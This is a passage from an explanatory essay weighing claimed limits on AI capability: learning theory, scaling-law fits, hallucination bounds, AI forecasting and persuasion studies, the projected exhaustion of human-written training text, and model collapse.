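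Real problems come from a much smaller set than the No Free Lunch theorem covers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well the distribution of real problems fits the learner's inductive bias. The paper also discusses "universal" learners, which prefer simple answers and provably succeed whenever the truth is simple. They can't be run as software, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but they show that one broad bias can be enough for a very wide range of problems. The Ingenia theorem failed on a similar premise, since it required a method that learns under any distribution.

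### The curse of dimensionality

Another counting argument concerns the number of examples a learner needs. Covering a square of side 1 with points 0.1 apart takes 10 × 10 = 100 points. A cube takes 1,000, and a 100-dimensional cube takes 10^100. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, because each pixel has three colour values. A learner that needed a nearby example for every possible picture would need about 10^150,528 examples, yet the first classifiers to do well on ImageNet learned from about 1.2 million.

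The arithmetic correctly bounds the number of points needed to cover a space, but learning requires that many examples only under two assumptions. The first is that the target could change in any way from each point to the next. If the target is instead a weighted sum of 100 inputs plus a constant, 101 well-chosen examples determine it everywhere. The second is that the data fill the space. Photographs of real objects occupy a tiny, highly structured part of it, while a picture with random pixel values looks like television static. Moving a camera around a chair changes all 150,528 numbers, but a few quantities, such as angle and distance, are enough to describe the change.

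Engineers also build in knowledge that reduces the number of examples a model needs. The early ImageNet networks applied the same small filters at every position in a picture, so a filter that learned to detect an edge in one corner could also detect it in the others.

Both results show that learning without assumptions is hopeless. Engineers can choose the assumptions, so neither result gives a capability ceiling for AI. Some targets are still out of reach, such as the encrypted messages in Guerzhoy's objection.

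### Scaling laws are fitted curves

Scaling laws bear more directly on AI, since laboratories use them to plan training runs. They relate a model's loss to its size and training data. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws in which the loss falls towards zero as the model, the data and the computation grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used a formula with a floor:

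L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model being too small, and the third is the loss due to training on too little text. E is the loss that remains when both N and D are infinite.

This formula is an empirical fit, not a result derived from a theory of learning. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the five constants that fitted best. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts a search from each of the 4,500 points on a grid of possible constants (5 × 6 × 6 × 5 × 5) and keeps the best result.

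Researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data and repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They found that the published constants did not fit the data adequately and had implausibly narrow error ranges. The original search had stopped too early, and rounding had made the constants worse. The table applies both sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same as DeepMind's Chinchilla.

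| | Original fit | Epoch refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.3658 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Data term with ten times the data | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.94 and 1.86 | 1.97 and 1.93 |

Ten times more data divides the data term by 10^β, which is 1.9 for the original constants and 2.3 for the refit. Dividing it by ten takes about 3,700 times more data in the original and about 540 times more in the refit. Both fits show the same general pattern of diminishing returns, which is what people have in mind when they say that scaling is running out.

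The original fit and the refit disagree about how much this model's loss can still fall. Their estimates of the loss floor, E, differ by 0.13, which is almost as much as the 0.157 that more parameters and data could ever remove under the refit. The two fits also imply different ways to divide computation between parameters and data. For a tenfold larger compute budget, the original constants call for 3.5 times as many tokens and 2.8 times as many parameters, while the refit calls for 3.1 and 3.3 times as many, respectively.

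### What the irreducible term means

E is usually explained as the randomness of text. After "My favourite colour is", no amount of training can make the next word certain. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens at every step, and a loss of 1.82 to choosing among 6.2. Any collection of text must have some floor of this kind.

But the E in the formula is extrapolated to infinite size from models of at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so the estimate is reliable only if the formula holds far outside the range of the data. *Skaling* (2026) tests this by holding out some training runs and predicting their results. On one large collection, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to, yet its errors were three times as large for runs far outside the fitted range as for those within it. When both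 formulas were fitted to a sparser selection of runs, its error far outside the range was six times that of a rival formula that combines N and D differently. The rival's advantage was much smaller when both were fitted using the full collection.

A floor on loss is also different from a ceiling on ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models. (These figures are lower than those in the table because the dataset is different.) The drop of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 separated a fluent chatbot from a model that could make good use of written reasoning. The post stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

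In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A formula like Hoffmann's with fixed constants can't produce this speed-up if data and parameters grow at a steady percentage rate, because loss would then fall more and more slowly. Either the inputs grew faster or the constants changed, as they do when engineers find a better architecture or better data.

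Part of the acceleration may also not be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays several doubts, including a change of tokenizer between models, the small held-out set, and Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration is an artifact. The new rate can't last, because loss can't go below zero, and at 0.156 a year it would fall from 0.76 to zero in about five years. The fall has to slow before then, because programmers make some arbitrary choices that no model could predict. OpenAI lists the lowest achievable value as unknown, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

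### Choosing the examples

The data term in a scaling law assumes that training examples are sampled randomly from a large source. Ben Sorscher and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022).

A toy problem shows how choosing examples can change a scaling law. Labels switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, and a learner has to find the place. With 1,000 examples at random positions, the gap between the last "no" and the first "yes" is about 0.002 wide. Halving the gap takes twice as many examples, which is a power law. The learner would do just as well with only the two examples on either side of the switch. If it could pick its own positions, it could always ask about the middle of the remaining gap. It would then reach a width of about 0.001 with ten examples, and every further example would halve it again.

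Sorscher and colleagues showed in theory that something similar can hold for larger problems. If a learner trains only on the examples that a good enough pruning metric ranks as most useful, and discards a larger share as the dataset grows, error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. They observed better than power-law scaling in ResNet image classifiers trained on pruned versions of CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. They also compared ten pruning metrics on ImageNet and developed one that takes little compute, needs no labels and performed about as well as the best metrics that use labels.

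The improvement depends on the quality of the metric, and later work found that many metrics fail when most of the data is discarded, which the exponential gains require. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score every example and keep the highest-scoring ones are unsuitable once they keep 30% or less of the data, so they can't improve on the power law in that range. In the toy problem, such a method might keep many points near the switch and none elsewhere, which would give the learner a distorted sample of the line.

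Results for language models have been better, probably because web text contains a lot of low-quality material. In 2023 Max Marion and colleagues at Cohere ranked web text by how well another language model predicted it, and got a better model by training on a selected 30% than on all of it. This useful gain comes from removing bad data and is not evidence of exponential scaling.

Pruning also does not relieve a shortage of text, because it reduces the computation spent on training but not the amount of text someone has to collect. In the toy problem, the learner needed 1,000 examples to find the two that mattered.

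### Must language models hallucinate?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often calibrated language models hallucinate, or make up plausible but false statements. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

1. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once.
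2. Hide one notice at random. The chance that the others don't contain the same birthday is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. So about 20% of future notices will also concern birthdays that the model has never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this way of estimating the unseen.
3. Pretraining teaches a model to produce statements about as often as they occur in real text. A model that does this well will produce birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time.
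4. It has no way to know those birthdays. There are 365 dates to choose from, so nearly all of its inventions are wrong.

In general,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − a small error

Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from step 3. The small error depends on the number of plausible falsehoods. If no single fact is much more common than the rest, *Innovation* (2026) gives this error as roughly K/|U|, where |U| is the number of possible statements absent from the training data and K is the maximum number of statements that can be true. Without that condition, the error grows with the size of the training set, and for a large enough set the bound no longer restricts anything.

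The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that memorizes all the facts it has seen and fills the remaining 20% with random unseen statements. This model is well calibrated and hallucinates at almost exactly the minimum rate. The bound is harder to measure on real systems. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the bound's terms varied a great deal with the type and size of model and with the data, so it examined only the qualitative relationship between them.

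The theorem's important premise is calibration, which here means that the model's output has to match the frequencies of true text. In everyday use, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicted a 30% chance. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday can express its uncertainty accurately, but it produces that phrase far more often than the training text did. It is therefore miscalibrated by the theorem's definition, and the bound does not imply that it must hallucinate.

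Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues made this explicit in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which states that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. The paper explains that base models come out calibrated because a large network can easily raise or lower the probabilities of all its likelier statements by a common factor. If doing so would reduce the loss, training hasn't finished. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can move a model away from calibration.

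"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still make things up after training because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that abstains. In a 2025 example from OpenAI, one of its models abstained on 52% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, got 22% right and 26% wrong. An older model abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong, yet it ranks higher by accuracy alone. The paper proposes that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

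Search changes another premise of the bound, which concerns facts missing from the training data. A model with a search engine can look up a birthday before it answers, so the share of missing facts depends on what the search can find. If the search finds nothing or returns a page that is wrong, the model still lacks the fact, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Abstaining and searching therefore remove the need to hallucinate, but neither supplies a fact that nobody wrote down.

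### Noise that no learner can predict

Chance limits the accuracy of every learner. If a coin is fair and nobody can observe how it is tossed, no forecaster will be right more than half the time in the long run. The same kind of limit applies to probability forecasts. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening on the best available information, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other forecast has a higher average score, so 0.21 is the irreducible error.

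The lowest achievable error in predicting a coin flip is a fundamental limit, but it depends on the information available to the predictor. High-speed video of the coin in the air would reduce it. The limit is also hard to establish for one-off events such as elections, because nobody knows the true probability of each outcome.

It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a perfect one. Someone who says 60% in the example above scores 0.22 on average, only 0.01 worse than the best possible score. The difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes about 340 independent questions of this kind before the average gap is twice its standard error.

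In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used irreducible error to argue for two ceilings, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect few real-world tasks in which AI can leave people far behind, as it has in chess. In many others, they think, the unavoidable error is high and people are already close to it. They made two predictions:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
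- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The argument assumes that some error is irreducible, which is certain, and that trained people are near the limit, which is a guess about a quantity nobody has measured. Forecasting results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. A 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that "superforecasters", the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Much of what looked like chance to the regular forecasters was therefore predictable.

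### Forecasting in 2026

AI forecasters have matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster on its benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which ask about one-off events. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance. It also notes that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024.

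Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes further objections, which are reasonable even though the company sells superforecasters' services. The humans in the comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. The benchmark also shows forecasters the current market price, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

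*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, follows up the second point by calculating what a forecaster would score if it just submitted the price it was shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If that gap is real, at least 17% of the market's error was reducible, but the sample is small.

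Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human scores by running new contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the top ten bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 against the humans in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero is a tie. The last gap is far too small to be significant, though four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

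So far these results fit the prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who allowed for AI to match trained people. *AI is not normal technology* counts the forecasting claim among those that events have falsified or soon will. That judgment is premature, but parity is also weak evidence for a ceiling. In the season when bots draw level with the best people, their score would be the same whether they were about to pass them or had reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Over the next few seasons, the bots' scores will rise well above zero in the first case and stay near zero in the second.

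There are reasons to expect a rise. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that an agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian election board's website. Such research brings in more information, which lowers the irreducible error itself. Some of the agents' faults are also simple, such as being unable to open some web pages. But people can use the same tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor would count a superforecaster with a software research assistant as a trained human with tools.

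The contests also cover only ordinary questions, not conditional ones such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that researchers still think the best humans are ahead on them.

### Persuasion in 2026

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change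 among people who had chatted to an AI about something else.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

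In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

In text conversations about policy, an AI was more persuasive than coached debaters, so trained people were not near the limit of persuasion there, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion between groups, and their accuracy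 mattered little.

Narayanan and Kapoor named speed as the main human limitation and judged it irrelevant in most areas. But typing speed mattered a good deal in arguments by text message, because people were limited by how fast they could write and an AI doesn't have that limit. The difference in speed would be smaller in spoken conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

Their study does not refute the prediction about self-interest. Changing an opinion on a policy requires no personal sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving up a small bonus to charity is a poor test, since people often donate willingly. The effects also faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on a new decision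 to donate was no longer detectable for either. Hackenburg and colleagues list decisions with higher stakes, such as votes and large donations, as future work.

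## Running out of human text

Laboratories train each generation of language models on more text than the last, and they use text far faster than people write it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to estimate when the text will run out. They published their first estimate in October 2022 and revised it heavily in June 2024. The revised version puts the most likely date at 2028.

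### How the estimate works

The 2024 calculation uses the amount of text on the public web to estimate the year when a single training run would consume all the text worth using.

1. Measure the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a clean sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google finds 2.5 billion pages with it, Google lists about 250 billion pages, which was the median of their 100 estimates. The text on those pages comes to about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.
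2. Remove text that is too poor to train on. They judged 10 to 40% usable, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens.
3. Allow for repetition. A model still learns something when it reads a text again, and they count this as multiplying the stock by two to five. The range becomes roughly 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, with a central estimate near 400 trillion.
4. Project demand. Training datasets have been growing by about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.4-fold. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in the spring of 2024. The effective stock is 27 times as large, and at that rate demand takes 3.8 years to grow 27-fold, which gives early 2028.

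Their 80% interval for the date when the stock of human text runs out is 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary published with the revision, puts the stock at 300 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion, and estimates that the training run that exhausts it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The 400 trillion figure gives a similar amount of compute. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, 400 trillion tokens suit a model with 20 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (2 × 10^13) × (4 × 10^14), or 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

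Errors in the estimated stock of text have a relatively small effect on the projected date when it runs out, because demand grows exponentially. If the web held twice as much usable text, the date would be 0.8 years later, and if it held ten times as much, 2.6 years later.

### Why the date moved by four years

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues gave 2024 as the median date for running out of high-quality text, meaning text that had passed a filter such as peer review for scientific papers or upvotes for web pages. They added up digitized books, papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, and estimated a total of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. The largest datasets already held 2 trillion words. They thought ordinary web text would last into the 2030s or 2040s.

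Two findings by other researchers raised the estimated stock of usable text. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated collections do, which multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model could train on the same text up to about four times with little loss compared with fresh text, which is the source of the multiplier in step 3. Together with some changes of method, these findings raised the estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 or 400 trillion. Demand that grows 2.4-fold a year takes about four years to grow by that factor, which accounts for the whole shift from 2024 to 2028.

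The change came from how researchers valued text already on the web, not from any new text. The 2022 paper had listed better ways of extracting good data from poor sources as a reason its forecast might fail. Epoch's post about the paper, *Will we run out of ML data?*, called the paper's assumption of steady trends and no major innovations "unrealistic".

Repetition is the less certain of the two gains. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the usual ways of repeating data eventually lead to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) asserts that the high-quality public text used for frontier training has already run out, forcing developers to repeat it.

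Whether that is true depends on what a developer can collect. *UltraX* (2026) puts RedPajama-v2, an open collection of web text, at about 30 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40% of those are usable, that leaves 3 to 12 trillion, fewer than Llama 3 used. A developer who relies on ready-made collections may well have run out, but one who can crawl and filter the whole indexed web has not, according to Epoch's figures.

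### What the estimate takes for granted

The number of tokens of public, human-written text is limited, but inferring a ceiling on AI capability from that limit requires several assumptions. The delays in this table are calculated assuming that any new material is as usable as web text and that demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Premise | What lies outside it | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
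| The material is public | All text on the web, including closed platforms: about 3,100 trillion tokens | About 2 years later |
| It is text | Images worth a few hundred trillion tokens, video worth about 1,000 trillion | About 1.5 years later |
| People made it | Synthetic text, which has no fixed stock | Depends on whether models learn anything new from it |
| Usable tokens are all worth the same | Better filtering, more efficient learning | 2.6 years later for each factor of ten |
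| Demand stays on trend | Different ratios of text to parameters | 2025 to 2030 |

Estimates of the amount of private text are rough. Villalobos and colleagues assume that three billion Facebook users each write about one post and five comments a month, which comes to about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, so scaling up suggests that closed platforms hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. Starting from Reddit instead gives 140 trillion. They doubt that developers will use such text at scale, because of legal obstacles and because it is split among rival companies.

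The number of text tokens an image is worth is uncertain. One earlier study found that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image-reading software often uses hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues settled on 30 per image and 30 per second of video. At those rates, neither images nor video would change the projected date of running out by much, but cameras can produce video much faster than people can write. If all the image sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce 1,000 times as much video as the web now holds. Token counts measure volume rather than how much a model could learn, and most of this video would show nothing of interest.

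Phones are another private source. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, estimate that smartphones generated about 33 exabytes of data in five years. They propose training models across the phones, so that the data never leave the devices. Their estimate assumes about one gigabyte per device and doesn't show how much of the data a language model could use.

The last row concerns a choice developers make about cost. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, ten times the recommended ratio. Such a model performs slightly worse for its training budget but is smaller and therefore cheaper to run. If every developer went to 100 times the ratio, demand would have used up the stock by 2025. Developers can also lower the ratio by holding the text fixed and adding parameters. Epoch AI calculates that this would allow up to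 two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains flatten, which is nearly three more years at fivefold growth in computation a year. Under this model, even if the text runs out in 2028, progress would slow into the early 2030s rather than stop suddenly, and Epoch AI expects new techniques to arrive in time.

### Peak data, and what the laboratories did next

Sutskever put the problem more bluntly in his December 2024 talk, saying "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (Nieman Lab, 2024). Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he compared training data to a fossil fuel that people use once and that had now run out. According to The Decoder, he named three ways forward: agents, synthetic data (which he called a "big challenge") and more computation when a model answers.

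He had good grounds for saying that the supply isn't growing. Villalobos and colleagues found that the size of Google's index had fluctuated around a stable level for about a decade, perhaps because dead links cancel out new pages or because Google caps the index. The claim that the supply had run out was harder to support, because Llama 3 was trained on about 3% as many tokens as the indexed web holds. But employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were saying at the time that their next models were falling short of expectations, according to press reports relayed in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

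*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, distinguishes six sources of data: existing public datasets, web crawling, a company's own products, licences, new work by paid people, and model output. Epoch's stock covers only the first two, so developers have four other ways to get data.

Much of the synthetic text used in pretraining starts from human documents. *RePro* (2025) reports that standard filtering discards a large portion of collected web text. It trains a model to rewrite such text, rewarding it for quality and for staying faithful to the source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that keeps producing new training text from the same human documents, with a reward for text that helps the model being trained. Methods like these recover material that step 2 of the estimate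 discards.

Reinforcement learning relies on a different supply, tasks whose results can be checked reliably. A model can attempt the same task thousands of times, so the number of checkable tasks matters more than the number of tokens. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that laboratories reportedly now used more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, and that from what he heard they all had teams producing new training environments. He also pointed out that a long attempt yields little learning. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took many thousands of tokens.

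Companies also buy data from experts, who write problems, worked solutions and corrections. Bought text can't replace the web by volume. If a professional writes 200,000 words a year, or about 250,000 tokens, matching Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take 60 million professionals a year and cost $3 trillion at $50,000 each. So the purchases make sense only if an expert's token is worth far more than a web page's, whereas measuring the stock of text in tokens counts them equally. Companies seem to think expert data is worth that much more. Meta paid about $14 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of labelled data, although the deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta.

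### Did pretraining slow down?

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months the company's gains came only from later stages of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, whereas earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times more than the one before.

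The cause was probably not a shortage of text, since other laboratories had the same internet and kept making progress. SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs in the same period, and that OpenAI has since fixed its problems. Sutskever still told Patel that pretraining data are "very clearly finite", but he also thought that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. OpenAI's published loss figures fell faster after February 2026 than before it, which is consistent with OpenAI having fixed its problems, subject to the doubts already mentioned about a changed tokenizer.

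Dataset sizes followed Epoch's trend for at least a year. A 2.4-fold increase from Llama 3 would be 36 trillion tokens by spring 2025. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 that spring, and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Neither figure counts only human text, because Alibaba generated trillions of the Qwen3 tokens with its earlier models and Meta's total includes images. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used only 14.8 trillion.

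The leading American laboratories don't publish dataset sizes, but these can be roughly estimated from the computation used in training. The largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of it had gone into pretraining at the recommended ratio, the run would have used about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Some went into reinforcement learning, so the true figure is probably lower. After two more years of growth at 2.4-fold a year, a run starting from 40 trillion tokens would use a little over half the stock. No public data show whether the laboratories kept to that pace after 2025.

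### Model collapse

Whether synthetic text can fill the gap depends on what happens when models are trained on text written by other models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known warning in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model wrote continuations of passages from those articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the artificial dataset, had it write the next one, and continued for nine generations. Over the generations the models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

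Rare material disappears first when models train on earlier models' output. Suppose a phrase appears once in a dataset of 1,000 items, and each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training data. If the next dataset is 1,000 items sampled from that model, the chance that it does not contain the phrase is 0.999^1000, or 37%. Once the phrase is missing, later models cannot recover it. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 73% after five generations and 83% after nine.

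The result in this example depends on replacing each dataset with the next, which developers have no reason to do. Human text from before chatbots still exists. In Shumailov and colleagues' own tests, the decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues focused on this point in their reply, also in 2024, in which they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. Their proof concerns linear regression, but estimating the average height of a population shows the idea.

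1. Measure T people. Their average misses the true one by a random error with variance σ²/T, where σ is the spread of heights.
2. Generate T artificial heights scattered around that average, throw the real ones away, and take a new average. It inherits the old error and adds a fresh one of the same size. After n generations the variance is n times σ²/T.
3. Now keep everything instead. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool, so it moves the average by 1/n of its fresh error. The variance is then (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) times σ²/T, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original.

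After nine generations, replacing the data makes the variance 9 times as large, while accumulating them makes it 1.54 times as large. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models trained on children's stories and in generators of images and molecules.

However, 1.54 is still more than 1, and in this setting the artificial heights never helped, because they contained no information about the population beyond the original measurements. Avoiding collapse is therefore a weaker result than overcoming a shortage of data, which requires information from outside the model, such as from a compiler that runs a generated program or a human document that the model rewrites.

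Others have tried to show that accumulation isn't always safe either. The pool grows with every generation, so training on all of it takes ever more computation, and later experiments with a fixed-size sample from the pool found a decline somewhere between the two cases. Elvis Dohmatob, Julia Kempe and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in a regression setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from helping. In the height example, if 1% of the entries come from a generator whose people are 10 cm too tall, the average will be 0.1 cm too high, however many entries there are. If σ is 7 cm, ordinary sampling error falls to that size after about 5,000 entries, and beyond that more data of the same mix hardly help.

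That argument assumes a constant bias and a learner that can't tell the two kinds of entry apart. Developers can lower the floor by filtering generated text or improving the generator, but they have less control over what they crawl. Villalobos and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, roughly 9% of the indexed web, though much of it stays in private conversations.

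### Where data are still scarce

Epoch AI observed in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the output. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary language having no objective standard of correctness, so a model that judges its own essays has no independent check. They add that generated text favours common ways of writing and under-represents rare ones.

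Smaller languages have this problem on top of a shortage of text. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English. A language with 0.1% of the web's text would have an effective stock of about 400 billion tokens on Epoch's central estimate, less than 3% of what Llama 3 used. Models transfer much of what they learn from one language to another, but this transfer can't supply facts and expressions that exist only in the smaller language.

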